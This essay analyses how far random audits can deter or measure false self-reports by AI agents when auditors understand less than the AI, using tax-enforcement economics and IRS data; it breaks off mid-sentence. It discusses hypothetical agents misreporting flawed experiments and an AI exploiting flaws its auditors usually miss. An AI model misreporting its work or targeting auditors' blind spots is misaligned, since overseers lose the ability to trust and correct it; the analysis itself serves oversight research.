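# Auditing AI self-assessments when the auditor knows less than the AI

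## Self-reports, random audits and the competence premise

Many institutions let people and firms report on their own conduct. For example, taxpayers state their income and factories file emissions figures. The authority accepts most reports without close reading, examines a random few thoroughly, and punishes anyone whose report turns out to be false. Because nobody knows in advance which reports will be examined, a few examinations can keep many people honest.

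AI developers have drifted into something similar with their own systems. An AI agent (a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a code editor) finishes its work and reports on it, and often someone accepts the report and moves on. In the human versions, people mostly take for granted that an auditor who looks closely will see what is wrong. Whether the old logic carries over to AI depends on whether that assumption still holds.

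A self-assessment, or self-report, is a report by a person, a firm or an AI on the quality, correctness or compliance of its own work. A misreport is a false self-report, whether deliberate or mistaken. The overseer accepts or rejects the work, and the auditor examines particular pieces of it. In a random audit, the auditor thoroughly examines cases that the overseer picks by chance, so that the audited party cannot know which ones to be careful about.

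A freelance translator earned 70,000 last year but declares 60,000. The tax office will probably never check. If it does, an inspector who can't translate can still ask for bank statements, add up the payments and find the undeclared 10,000.

Suppose a research team asks an AI agent to test whether a new training recipe makes a language model better at arithmetic. The agent works overnight and returns a table, a conclusion that the new recipe is better, and a statement that the experiment was sound. But the agent tried twenty settings for the new recipe and only one for the old, so the comparison was unfair. The logs contain everything an auditor needs to find this flaw, but an auditor who only checks the calculations will find no errors. The auditor must also know that a fair comparison gives both recipes the same amount of tuning. This flaw is relatively easy to catch because practitioners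 know to look for it.

### What AI systems report about their own work

The simplest AI self-assessment is the completion report, an agent's message that the code works, the tests pass and the task is done. Such reports now cover substantial work. By October 2026 OpenAI's agents were completing an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to the November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that apparently completed assignments can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction.

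The success rates depend partly on AI judgment. For the September instalment of *Research acceleration*, OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded, on tasks whose outcome it could establish. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a 76% success rate for its Claude models on the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026. Another instance of Claude judged those results, which is close to self-assessment.

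AI systems also write research conclusions. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings with each other. Their score was the share they closed of the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of that gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours. This conclusion was easy to accept largely because people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, so nobody had to follow the agents' reasoning to read the score. The score gave no indication that the result would fail to transfer cleanly to production-scale models, as it later did.

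Safety assessment is the third place where AI judges AI. An automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes to Anthropic's codebase for bugs and security flaws before they can be merged. The practice has spread well beyond the AI companies. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the publisher LeadDev, in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote.

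### How much of it people read

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Outsiders can't see how closely the companies' staff read that code, but the volume of AI work limits how closely they can. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, so a researcher who did nothing but check would have about nineteen minutes for each hour of agent work. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote this year, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

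In August, about 30,000 agents worked simultaneously on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions for that month, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Automated monitors sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers, or one for every four or five million decisions. Staff also see some of what their own agents do. The monitors pick cases that look wrong, so a misreport that looks fine to a monitor will not reach a person this way. A random audit would give it the same chance of reaching one as any other report.

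In public code repositories, outsiders can count how often humans review AI agents' work. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) that AI agents had opened on the hosting site GitHub. Their counts imply that 84% had no recorded human review. In repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people, the share without recorded human review was almost the same for both, at about 70% for agents' work and 69% for people's. Open-source maintainers also skip formal review of each other's work, and a maintainer can read a change and merge it without recording a review.

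Bodkin and colleagues found much more review in a different population, merged changes in the repositories of AI developers and of larger organisations with notable AI projects. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use, but this gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate on the AI-assisted changes and to 46% on the others. The drop suggests that reviewers are paying less attention to each line, though cleaner code could also explain it.

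Reviewers' own accounts also suggest that they often approve AI-generated code without fully checking or understanding it. In the LeadDev survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, but 58% said they understand the intent and not every detail, and another 11% mostly check that the code runs and passes tests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study with 203 developers, found that 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents, while only 20% reported logging or auditing what the agents had done along the way. In a Sonar survey covered by TechRadar's *Devs don't trust AI code*, just 48% of developers said they always check AI code before committing it. A TestMu AI report, described in TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code*, found that 81% of software teams have merged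 AI code they did not fully understand. Sonar, TestMu AI and the LeadDev survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, all sell tools for checking software, so they gain from findings that people check too little.

These figures are normal for a system of self-reporting. A tax office also leaves most returns unread, and self-reporting only works if most reports can go unread. But because so few reports are examined closely, the system depends heavily on whether those examinations would find anything.

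### The argument

The worry about AI self-assessments can be set out in five steps.

1. Overseers can trust self-assessments that they have not checked because the threat of an audit deters misreporting.
2. The threat deters only if an audit would probably expose a misreport that is there.
3. Exposing a misreport takes an auditor who is competent to judge the work, or something that can stand in for that competence.
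4. For some of the work that AI systems do, overseers have neither.
5. So for that work, the success of self-reporting among humans gives no reason to trust the self-assessment.

Deterrence only partly explains why taxpayers can be trusted. Many would declare their income out of conscience or habit even if they expected no audit. An AI developer might similarly hope that training its models to be honest would make audits matter less. That may be right, but trust based on honesty rather than deterrence needs its own evidence, which the tax system cannot supply.

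Deterrence also doesn't prevent honest mistakes, and the agent that tuned one recipe and neglected the other may have made one. Audits can still show how often reports are wrong and let the developer fix whatever caused the errors. Both uses require an auditor competent enough to find the errors, even if nobody is trying to deceive anyone.

How well an overseer can audit an AI depends largely on what can substitute for the overseer's own competence. An overseer who understands nothing about weather models can still compare the forecasts with the weather, and a proof-checking program can certify a theorem that the overseer can't follow. Such substitutes are easiest to find for crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, and harder to find for fuzzy tasks, which lack such criteria and on which experts may disagree.

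The most disputable step is the claim that some AI work has neither a competent auditor nor a stand-in. Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before that output passes expert understanding. On that view, the competence problem lies mostly in the future, at least for code. In the LeadDev survey, however, only 18% of respondents said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system, which hints that a more local version of the problem already exists. Somebody in the company could probably judge the change, but the audit depends on whether the person reviewing it can.

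The conclusion removes only one reason for believing AI self-assessments. It does not imply that they are false, or even likely to be false.

### Competence and the other ways an audit can fail

In this argument, competence means the ability to tell sound work from unsound work, given full access, a realistic amount of time and no incentive to overlook problems. Audits also fail when the auditor lacks access, time or independence, and the remedies differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) treats independence, access and expertise as separate requirements for anyone who audits an AI company. Time and the volume of work should be treated separately too.

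The familiar requirement for an auditor is independence. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while also selling it consulting services. Andersen approved accounts that Enron later had to restate, although it employed people who were competent to check them.

In 2026, the nonprofit METR studied the pace of AI development inside Anthropic using internal data and staff interviews. Anthropic redacted much of the published report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. Even an outside expert as good as METR's staff cannot check the redacted parts without access to them.

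Most code reviewers complain about a shortage of time. In the LeadDev survey, 67% said that pull requests had grown. Harjot Gill, who runs CodeRabbit, told Kerner that nobody can read them line by line and still do the rest of the job, "so people skim." A reviewer who skims can miss a bug they would have caught if given an afternoon.

Random audits can solve the problem of having too many reports to check. Suppose a share *f* of all reports is false and an audit of a false report exposes it with probability *d*. Then *n* random audits expose at least one false report with probability 1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ, whatever the total number of reports, as long as it is much larger than *n*. If 5% of reports are false and every audit of a false one exposes it, 90 audits have a 99% chance of exposing at least one, whether the agents filed ten thousand reports or a billion. If *d* is only 10%, the same 90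 audits have a 36% chance and it takes about 920 to get back to 99%, while if *d* is zero, no number of audits helps.

An auditor short of competence is in that last position, or near it. Give the auditor of the overnight experiment all the logs, a free month, no stake in the answer and nothing else to examine. If the flaw sits in a statistical method that the auditor never learned, the audit still ends with a clean report. (With ten free years the auditor could learn the field, which is why the definition says a realistic amount of time.)

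Real cases are rarely this clear-cut. Anthropic ran its automated reviewer over past code changes and found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its claude.ai website. Skilled engineers had let those bugs through, but we can't tell from this figure alone whether they were unable to see them or were in a hurry.

Accounting research has a definition that helps to sort these failures. Linda DeAngelo proposed in 1981 that the quality of an audit is the joint probability, as the market assesses it, that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring audit quality*, count this among the two most cited definitions in the field. The other, from DeFond and Zhang in 2014, speaks of "greater assurance of high financial reporting quality", which describes what a good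 audit delivers but does not divide the auditor's job into parts. DeAngelo's version does:

P(discover and report) = P(discover) × P(report, given discovery)

An auditor who finds 90% of breaches and reports half of those has a quality of 45%, as does one who finds half and reports 90% of those. The two look equally good from outside, but the first needs protection from the client, while the second needs training, better access or more time. Independence affects whether auditors report the breaches they find. When AI work is beyond the overseer's competence, the difficulty is in finding breaches, and it remains even if the auditor reports every breach they find.

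## How random audits deter: the chance of inspection and the chance of detection

DeAngelo's formula applies once an audit is under way, but someone deciding whether to misreport may never be audited. They need to weigh how likely an audit is, how likely it is to find the misreport, and what they would lose if it did.

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated breaking the law as an ordinary economic choice. People offend if they expect to be better off that way than by spending their time and money on something else. Suppose a person's income would be Y, counting the proceeds of the offence, and a conviction would cost them F. The expected utility of offending is then

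P·U(Y − F) + (1 − P)·U(Y)

where P is the probability of conviction and U is the utility the person gets from a given income. Someone who is risk neutral cares only about the average outcome, which is Y − P·F. For that person, raising the chance of conviction by a tenth deters exactly as much as raising the punishment by a tenth.

Becker's P covers everything that has to happen between the offence and the verdict. In a system of random audits, the overseer first has to pick the report, which happens with the inspection probability *p*. Then the audit has to expose the misreport, which happens with the detection probability *d*. So P = *p·d*. Write *g* for the gain from misreporting and *F* for the total loss if caught, including any gain the misreporter has to hand back. Compared with an honest report, a misreport brings in *g* and costs *p·d·F* on average, so it doesn't pay as long as

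*p·d·F* ≥ *g*

This is the deterrence condition.

Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the same reasoning to income tax in 1972. In their model, a taxpayer decides how much income to hide roughly as an investor decides how much to put into a risky asset. Sandmo later restated the result in *An Evasive Topic*, writing that the taxpayer hides some income whenever the tax rate is higher than the penalty rate multiplied by the probability of detection. Suppose the translator who hid 10,000 faces a tax rate of 30% and a penalty rate of 60%, which replaces the tax on hidden income. The translator would pay 3,000 for reporting the money or 6,000 if caught hiding it, so hiding it costs less on average unless the chance of getting caught is at least 50%. Sandmo puts realistic audit rates well below 10%.

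In this model, a cautious taxpayer and a bold one start evading at the same point, because hiding a very small sum carries hardly any risk. Caution only affects how much they hide. But some misreports can't be made small. If an agent can only claim that the tests pass or admit that they don't, a cautious one might stay honest even when lying would benefit it on average.

### When auditors miss things

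Suppose an AI gains 100 by misreporting and loses 5,000 if it is caught. If every audit of a misreport exposes it, the overseer needs to audit only 2% of reports, since 2% of 5,000 is 100. If audits expose half of the misreports they examine, the overseer needs to audit 4% of reports. If they expose 10%, the overseer needs to audit 20%, and if they expose 2%, the overseer needs to audit every report. Below a 2% detection rate, no amount of auditing deters misreporting, because the AI's expected loss is less than 100 even if the overseer audits everything.

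So more audits can make up for weaker auditors, but only until *d* falls to *g/F*. (The calculation also assumes that *d* stays put as audits become more common, although people who expect more audits may hide things better.)

Even above that floor, weak audits are often an inefficient use of the overseer's time. Suppose that a quick audit takes one hour and has a *d* of 0.1, while a thorough one takes five hours and never misses. For every 1,000 reports, the overseer needs either 200 quick audits, which take 200 hours, or 20 thorough ones, which deter just as well and take 100 hours.

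Models of auditing often leave out *d*, the chance that an audit detects a false claim. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies how an agency should audit people who may misstate their circumstances, such as applicants for a benefit with a strict limit on assets. In its model, the expected gain from a false claim is the payment minus the penalty times the chance of an audit, because an audit always exposes a false claim. The paper also assumes the penalty is at least as large as the payment, so nobody who expects an audit would lie. If auditors can miss false claims, the penalty times *d* would have to be at least as large as the payment, which is the same floor as before.

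With the penalties their model uses, an audit has to establish only that a claim is false, not what the truth is. An auditor who can show that an experiment was unfair doesn't have to know what a fair one would have found.

Under the same model, audit rates should rise with the value of the report. With a flat penalty of 5,000 and perfect audits, a report worth 100 needs an audit rate of 2%, and one worth 1,000 needs 20%. A single rate would either waste audits on small reports or fail to deter large false ones.

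Assuming a penalty of fifty times the gain favors the overseer. Das and colleagues mention that China's export-control authority fines unlicensed exporters between five and ten times the illicit turnover. If we count the turnover as the gain, audits that catch every violation they inspect would have to cover 10% to 20% of exports to deter violations. Audits that catch less than that share of the violations they inspect could not deter them even by covering every export. With a penalty of twice the gain, as for the translator, both thresholds are 50%.

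One remedy for weak auditors is to punish harder. Becker noticed that if offenders are risk neutral, the cheapest policy is to convict very few of them and punish those few very heavily, because fines cost society much less than policing does. By the same logic, an overseer whose auditors catch only a tenth of the misreports they inspect could keep the audit rate at 2% and raise the penalty *F* from 5,000 to 50,000.

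This works only while the sanction can still be raised. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, cap the sanction at a maximum that they interpret as the offender's wealth, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent would be for an AI agent, or whether there is one. Becker also cites a common view among people with judicial experience that the chance of conviction matters more to offenders than the severity of the sentence. In his model this means that offenders like risk, so a tenfold increase in *F* doesn't fully make up for a tenfold drop in *d*. A tenfold increase in *p* fully makes up for that drop, whatever the offender's taste for risk, because *p* and *d* affect expected utility only through their product, *p·d*.

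Real taxpayers are more honest than the condition predicts. *Why do people pay taxes* (Dhami, 2007) reports that, at observed audit and penalty rates, tax evasion has an expected return of 91% to 98.5%. Returns that high should lead everyone to hide some income, but only about 30% of taxpayers do.

Sandmo offers several explanations. People may believe that audits are more common than they are. Some feel guilty about evasion, and in his model they evade only if the gain outweighs the guilt. And in most Western countries employers report wages directly to the tax office, so an employee who understates them is almost certain to be caught. This last explanation fits the theory best, because an auditor with an independent record only has to compare two numbers. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent would be a log or test result that the agent cannot alter, which would help only with claims it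 can settle.

### False alarms

So far an honest report has cost nothing. But an auditor who can't follow the work may also condemn good work, and then honest people have something to fear as well. Let *a* be the false-alarm rate, the chance that an audit condemns an honest and correct report. An honest reporter now loses *p·a·F* on average, and a misreporter gains *g* and loses *p·d·F*. Honesty is the better choice if

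*p*·(*d* − *a*)·*F* ≥ *g*

Kaplow and Shavell derive the same condition in terms of the chances of the two kinds of error. It means that catching misreports is not enough to deter them. An auditor who condemns everything has a detection probability of 1 but deters nobody, because honest people fare just as badly. An auditor who approves everything or tosses a coin doesn't deter anyone either. All three have *d* = *a*. An auditor with no grasp of the work also has *d* = *a*, and becoming stricter or more lenient changes *d* and *a* together.

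The table keeps the gain at 100 and the loss at 5,000. The last column shows an honest reporter's average loss per report when the overseer audits just enough to deter.

| Detection probability *d* | False-alarm rate *a* | Audit rate needed | Average loss to an honest reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5% | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 10% | 150 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 40% | 900 |
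| 0.1 | 0.05 | 40% | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | no rate is enough | – |

With *d* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.3, the overseer can still deter misreporting by auditing 10% of reports. But an honest reporter then loses 150 on average, which is more than the gain from a misreport. Many honest reporters will refuse to report, or avoid work that attracts audits, if they can.

Changing the penalty doesn't reduce the average loss to an honest reporter. If the overseer audits just enough to deter misreports, *p·F* equals *g*/(*d* − *a*), so the loss is *g·a*/(*d* − *a*), whether the overseer audits often and punishes lightly or audits rarely and punishes heavily. The overseer can reduce it only by finding auditors who are better at telling good work from bad, or by making misreports less profitable.

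In the formula, one extra percentage point of false alarms weakens deterrence as much as one extra point of missed misreports. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, tested the effects of both errors in two experiments in which participants chose whether to steal from others. Both errors weakened deterrence, but wrongful convictions weakened it more. They explain the difference entirely by expected utility, without assuming any special outrage at injustice. Ordinary risk aversion can produce such a difference, because a fine hurts an honest person more than a thief who still has some of the proceeds.

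### The price of a confession

Most self-reporting systems also want people to admit what they did wrong. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a person first decides whether to do something harmful and then whether to confess. Anyone who confesses pays a reduced sanction *r*, and the authority doesn't examine them. Anyone who stays silent runs the usual risk of an examination and the full sanction. A violator therefore confesses if

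*r* ≤ *p·d·F*

If the authority sets *r* equal to the expected sanction for silence, the temptation to do harm is the same as it was without confessions, but the authority no longer has to examine the people who confess. Kaplow and Shavell show that errors in examinations increase this saving, because the authority has to examine more of the people who stay silent. Errors also mean that if every guilty person confesses, everyone the authority then punishes for a false denial is innocent.

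Under the formula, the less able auditors are to detect violations, the lower the penalty for confessing must be. Suppose the authority examines 10% of those who stay silent and the full sanction is 5,000. With perfect auditors, violators will confess as long as the penalty for confessing is no more than 500. The limit falls to 250 at *d* = 0.5 and to 50 at *d* = 0.1. If auditors can't detect the violation at all, violators will confess only if there is no penalty for doing so. Kaplow and Shavell describe the same pattern in police work, where a suspect who confesses while the police have little evidence should get a large reduction in the sanction, and one who waits until they have plenty should get a small one.

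A low penalty for confessing can make the violation itself worthwhile. Suppose a shortcut is worth 100 to whoever takes it. Taking it and confessing brings a net loss if the penalty for confessing is 250, but a net gain if the penalty is 50. In this example, the switch from loss to gain comes at *d* = 0.2, where the limit on *r* is exactly 100. With weaker auditors, the overseer can still get honest reports, but those who take the shortcut and confess will gain by doing so.

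Even so, honest accounts of bad work are worth having. The agent that tuned only one of its two training recipes could have said so in its report, and the research team would have known to discount the result. A team that rejects every report admitting to a flaw, and rarely finds the flaws that agents leave out, gives agents more reason to hide flaws than to admit them. Kaplow and Shavell thought law enforcement often makes this mistake. They wrote that the penalty reduction for confessing is frequently modest, even where violators who keep quiet have a good chance of escaping punishment.

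They also considered why people might stay silent under a scheme that should make them confess. Some don't know they have anything to confess. A firm may use a chemical without knowing that it is regulated as toxic, and people who believe they have complied won't confess for any discount. An AI that is honestly mistaken about its own work is in the same position.

An average detection probability is misleading when violators know that their particular violation is hard to detect. Suppose that auditors catch 90% of one kind of flaw and 1% of another, and that both are equally common. The average detection probability, *d*, is about 0.46. Auditing 5% of reports with a penalty of 5,000 then gives an expected loss of about 114, which seems enough to deter someone who would gain 100. But someone who knows which kind of flaw the auditors usually miss will compare that gain with 2.50, the expected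 loss for that kind. An AI that understands the work better than its auditors may well know which flaws they usually miss.

### Deterring misreports and measuring them

Random audits can also measure how much of the work is faulty, even if the agents doing it don't care about penalties, as long as they can't tell which pieces the overseer will examine.

How well audits deter misreporting depends on the share of reports audited, while how precisely they measure the fault rate depends mostly on the number audited. Suppose an overseer has time for 300 perfect audits. If there are 10,000 reports, the audit rate is 3%, and a penalty of 5,000 makes the expected loss from misreporting 150, enough to deter a gain of 100. If there are a billion reports, the same 300 audits measure the fault rate just as precisely, but the chance of auditing any one misreport falls to about one in 3.3 million. Deterring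 a gain of 100 would then take a penalty of more than 330 million. At that scale, human audits can still measure the quality of AI work, but they will barely deter misreporting unless the penalties are enormous.

Auditors who miss faults need larger samples. Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing whether people understand the AI research they are responsible for. They calculate that if 25% of contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If auditors noticed only a fifth of the failures, those 17 audits would have a 58% chance of finding one, and a 99% chance would require 90 audits.

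Those figures treat each audit as an independent chance to notice a fault. That is reasonable if auditors miss faults because they are tired or in a hurry. But if they miss them because they don't know the relevant statistics, they will miss the same fault every time. Suppose that all the faults are of one kind and there is a 20% chance that the auditing team knows how to recognise it. Then the probability of exposing a fault is about 20% whether the team does 17 audits, 90 or 9,000. Adding a second team with different training would help more than having the first team do more audits.

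A clean record is also harder to interpret when *d* is low. The earlier formula for *n* audits implies that 300 clean audits let the overseer rule out, with 95% confidence, any fault rate above roughly 3/(300·*d*). This bound is about 1% with perfect auditors, 5% at *d* = 0.2, and 100% at *d* = 0.01, where the audits have ruled out almost nothing. The overseer sees the same 300 clean reports in each case and can't tell which bound applies without an independent estimate of *d*.

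False alarms complicate measurement in much the same way as they complicate deterrence. If a share *f* of the work is faulty, auditors condemn a share *fd* + (1 − *f*)*a* of what they examine. If the overseer knows *d* and *a*, they can work backwards from the observed share *m*:

*f* = (*m* − *a*)/(*d* − *a*)

Suppose *d* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.3, and auditors condemn 34% of a sample of 300. The best estimate of the true fault rate is 20%. But calculating it involves dividing by *d* − *a*, which is 0.2, and this multiplies the sampling error by five, so the 95% range runs from zero to about 47%. If perfect auditors had found faults in 20% of the same sample, the range would have been about 15% to 25%. If *d* equals *a*, auditors condemn the same share of the work however much of it is faulty, so their verdicts carry no information about quality.

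### Rare and irreversible harm

Measurement is most useful when no single fault matters much and the overseer has time to respond to the average. An upper bound of 1% on the fault rate may be acceptable for minor bugs, but it allows up to 10,000 faulty actions in a million. If a handful of those could do permanent damage, 300 clean audits provide little assurance.

An audit programme can fail because auditors don't recognise bad work, or because the bad work is sampled too late or not at all. Suppose an AI system must take 20 harmful actions to cause irreversible damage, and the overseer audits 2% of its actions at random. If auditors recognise every harmful action they examine, the chance of catching at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. If they recognise only a quarter, the chance is about 10%.

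Better auditors alone can't raise this above 33%, because most of the time the sample includes none of the 20 harmful actions. To have a 99% chance of catching at least one, the overseer would have to audit about 21% of all actions if the auditors recognise every harmful action they check, and about 82% if they recognise only a quarter of them. The 82% figure also assumes that the auditors' chance of recognising one harmful action is independent of whether they recognise the others. If there is instead a 25% chance that they can recognise this kind of harm at all, auditing every action gives only a 25% chance of catching it.

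Deterrence may also fail to prevent irreversible harm. Whoever causes the harm can gain more from it than they have to lose, in which case *g* is larger than *F* and they would not be deterred even if an audit were certain to happen and certain to detect what they did. The harm might also make them impossible to penalize. If a single action is enough to cause the harm, the chance of catching it is *p·d*, which is one in 200 for an audit rate of 2% and a *d* of 0.25. That figure includes audits that finish after the damage is done.

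## How human institutions audit people who know more than the auditor

The calculations above take the detection probability *d* as given, but real overseers mostly have to guess it. They tend to assume that a trained auditor who looks closely will find most of what is wrong. Income tax is a good test of that assumption because the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of returns and has tried to estimate how much its own examiners miss.

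The IRS estimates that its examiners miss nearly half of the income tax that individuals under-report. In random audits for tax years 2014 to 2016, what examiners found implied that individuals under-reported their income tax by $145 billion a year. Adding the IRS's estimate of what examiners had missed raised the total to $278 billion. These figures appear in *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Both totals include honest mistakes, which the IRS can't reliably separate from evasion. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) puts the annual loss from fraud between $116 billion and $304 billion.

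The overall figure overstates how well examiners detect unreported income, because it also includes wrongly claimed credits and deductions, and the correction for undetected income barely changes those amounts. For income alone, examiners found a little over a third of the missing tax, and the share varies by source.

| Source of the missing tax | Found by examiners | After correction | Share found |
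|---|---|---|---|
| Sole proprietors' income | $34 billion | $80 billion | 43% |
| Rents and royalties | $6 billion | $21 billion | 29% |
| Partnerships, S corporations, estates and trusts | $6 billion | $25 billion | 24% |
| Capital gains | $4 billion | $18 billion | 22% |
| All business and non-business income | $69 billion | $190 billion | 36% |
| Total, with credits, deductions and other items | $145 billion | $278 billion | 52% |

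These shares count dollars rather than false returns, so they are only a rough guide to *d*. They are still far below the near-certain detection that people tend to associate with a tax audit.

### How the IRS estimates what its examiners miss

The correction is called detection controlled estimation, and it relies on some examiners finding more than others. *The Tax Gap's Many Shades of Gray* (Hemel, Holtzblatt and Rosenthal, 2022) explains it with three examiners who audit similar returns from self-employed people. The first finds an average of $1,000 of unreported income per return, the second $5,000 and the third $10,000. If the taxpayers are alike, the difference must come from the examiners. The method therefore assumes that the first two would have found $10,000 if they had been as good as the third, so it multiplies the first examiner's findings by ten and the second's by two.

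The actual statistical model works through the tax return by type of income. It accounts for examiners' experience and generally requires each examiner to have audited at least 15 returns with the item in question. It then estimates what a hypothetical "best" examiner would have found on every return.

This benchmark is also the method's main weakness. If the best examiner finds a share *b* of the missing tax, the corrected total is *b* times the true total. The $190 billion for income is right if *b* is 1, but if *b* is 0.7, the true figure is about $271 billion. The audits can't reveal *b*, because the method uses only differences between examiners. Examiners don't differ on a kind of evasion that none of them finds, so the correction adds nothing for it.

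The method can also overestimate the tax gap, since the examiner who finds the most may just be the most aggressive. Hemel and colleagues report that in ordinary audits in fiscal years 2015 to 2019, only 63% of the extra tax that examiners recommended survived administrative appeals and abatements. The tax gap estimate counts examiners' recommendations in random audits even if the IRS or a court later reverses them, and the correction then scales up other examiners' findings to match those of the examiners who find the most.

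The other 37% is a share of recommended dollars, not of honest reports, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. Some of the disputed cases also involve fuzzy tasks, which have no clear answer. A competent examiner and a competent taxpayer can disagree about what shares in a private company are worth, or whether dinner with a client who is also a friend was a business expense.

The IRS can't easily check the correction. Its officials told GAO that they cannot audit the same taxpayer twice, so they can't send a second examiner to see what the first one missed. GAO also found that officials in the division that carries out the random audits were unfamiliar with the correction method, so the estimates weren't helping to improve examiner training. In July 2025 the IRS told GAO that it was developing a new method with an outside group. Johnson notes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy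 And Staffing Impacts* that the projections for 2022 draw on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016.

An AI developer is better placed in this respect, because it can give the same piece of AI work to ten auditors, none of whom knows what the others found, without burdening anyone but the auditors. Comparing their findings would show how much a typical auditor misses relative to the best one. But the comparison would not reveal a flaw that all ten miss, just as the tax estimates do not.

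### What nearly every examiner missed

Even after the correction, the IRS's *Distribution of Tax Year 2014-2015 Individual Income Tax and Self-Employment Tax Underreporting* (2024) estimates that people with true incomes above $1 million misreport 4% of their income, compared with between 8% and 10% for people with lower incomes. The IRS suggests this may be because richer people comply more, have more legal ways to shield income, or are harder to catch.

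*Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) found strong evidence that tax evaders with the highest incomes are harder to catch. The study pooled 105,167 random audits for tax years 2006 to 2013. Examiners found that people across most of the income distribution had left out 4% to 5% of their income, compared with 0.6% for the top 0.01%.

The researchers then looked at evasion found by the IRS's ordinary audits, which target returns the agency finds suspicious. In those years, these audits reached about 17% of the top 0.01% annually, and auditors recommended $967 million a year in extra tax for that group. Even if everyone they didn't audit had been honest, the group would have evaded at least 1.2% of the tax it owed, yet the random audits had put the figure below 0.05%. Chance could explain that difference if the unaudited taxpayers were all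 honest, but not if the ordinary audits caught half or less of the group's evasion.

Offshore accounts provided a more direct test. In 2008 the US government began a crackdown on hidden foreign accounts, and tens of thousands of people came forward over the following years. Of 187 people who had been randomly audited before they first reported a foreign account between 2009 and 2011, examiners had flagged fewer than five for failing to report one. In many of those audits, the examiner had not specifically checked for foreign accounts. But among 98 participants in the disclosure programme whose foreign-account reporting had been checked, examiners again flagged fewer than five.

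These samples are small and leave out anyone who stopped hiding an account because a random audit had caught them. To get around this, Guyton and colleagues also looked at the full set of random audits, which detected hidden accounts at far lower rates than the later disclosures imply. Nearly 7% of people in the top 0.01% eventually came forward.

Private businesses were the other large gap. Partnerships and S corporations (a common legal form for private companies) generally pay no income tax, and the owners report the profits on their own returns. An examiner auditing an owner could check whether the owner had copied the profit figure correctly, but rarely opened the business's return to see if the figure was right. In the random audits of individuals, examiners found that owners had left out 4.6% of this income. When the IRS randomly audited 4,515 S corporations directly, for tax years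 2003 and 2004, examiners found that the companies had left out 19.5% of their true net business income.

Even the direct audits probably missed a lot. Among large S corporations with owners in the top 0.1%, the rate that examiners found dropped to about 5%. But very rich owners of large S corporations were also unusually likely to use a scheme that the IRS regards as abusive, in which a business deducts "insurance" premiums paid to an offshore company with the same owner.

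In the random audits alone, the top 1% account for 11.4% of unreported income. Adding the researchers' estimates for offshore accounts and private businesses raises that share to 33%, with a range of 21% to 44% under their more cautious and more aggressive assumptions.

Problems with time, access and procedure explain much of this failure. Even a skilled examiner who never opens a company's books will miss what is in them, and no amount of accounting knowledge reveals a Swiss account that appears in no document. Skill probably mattered too. GAO describes a pilot in which two groups of IRS examiners, one that normally did the random audits and one that specialised in very wealthy taxpayers, separately reviewed returns with incomes above $30 million. The specialists generally picked out different issues from the other group. These were initial results about what deserved a closer look, and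 they don't establish that the specialists were right.

Guyton and colleagues stress that the limits they found apply to the audit procedures used from 2006 to 2013 and may not apply to random audits in general. Specialists with bank records could have found much more in the same random sample.

### Paying to be harder to catch

Even economists who let the chance of being caught vary had implicitly assumed that an audit always finds evasion. Guyton and colleagues drop that assumption. In their model, a taxpayer can pay a fixed cost to make evasion harder to detect, for example by setting up a shell company abroad.

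Suppose that concealment costs *k* and lowers the detection probability from *d*₀ to *d*₁. For a taxpayer who cares only about the average outcome, and has already decided how much to hide, it is worth paying if

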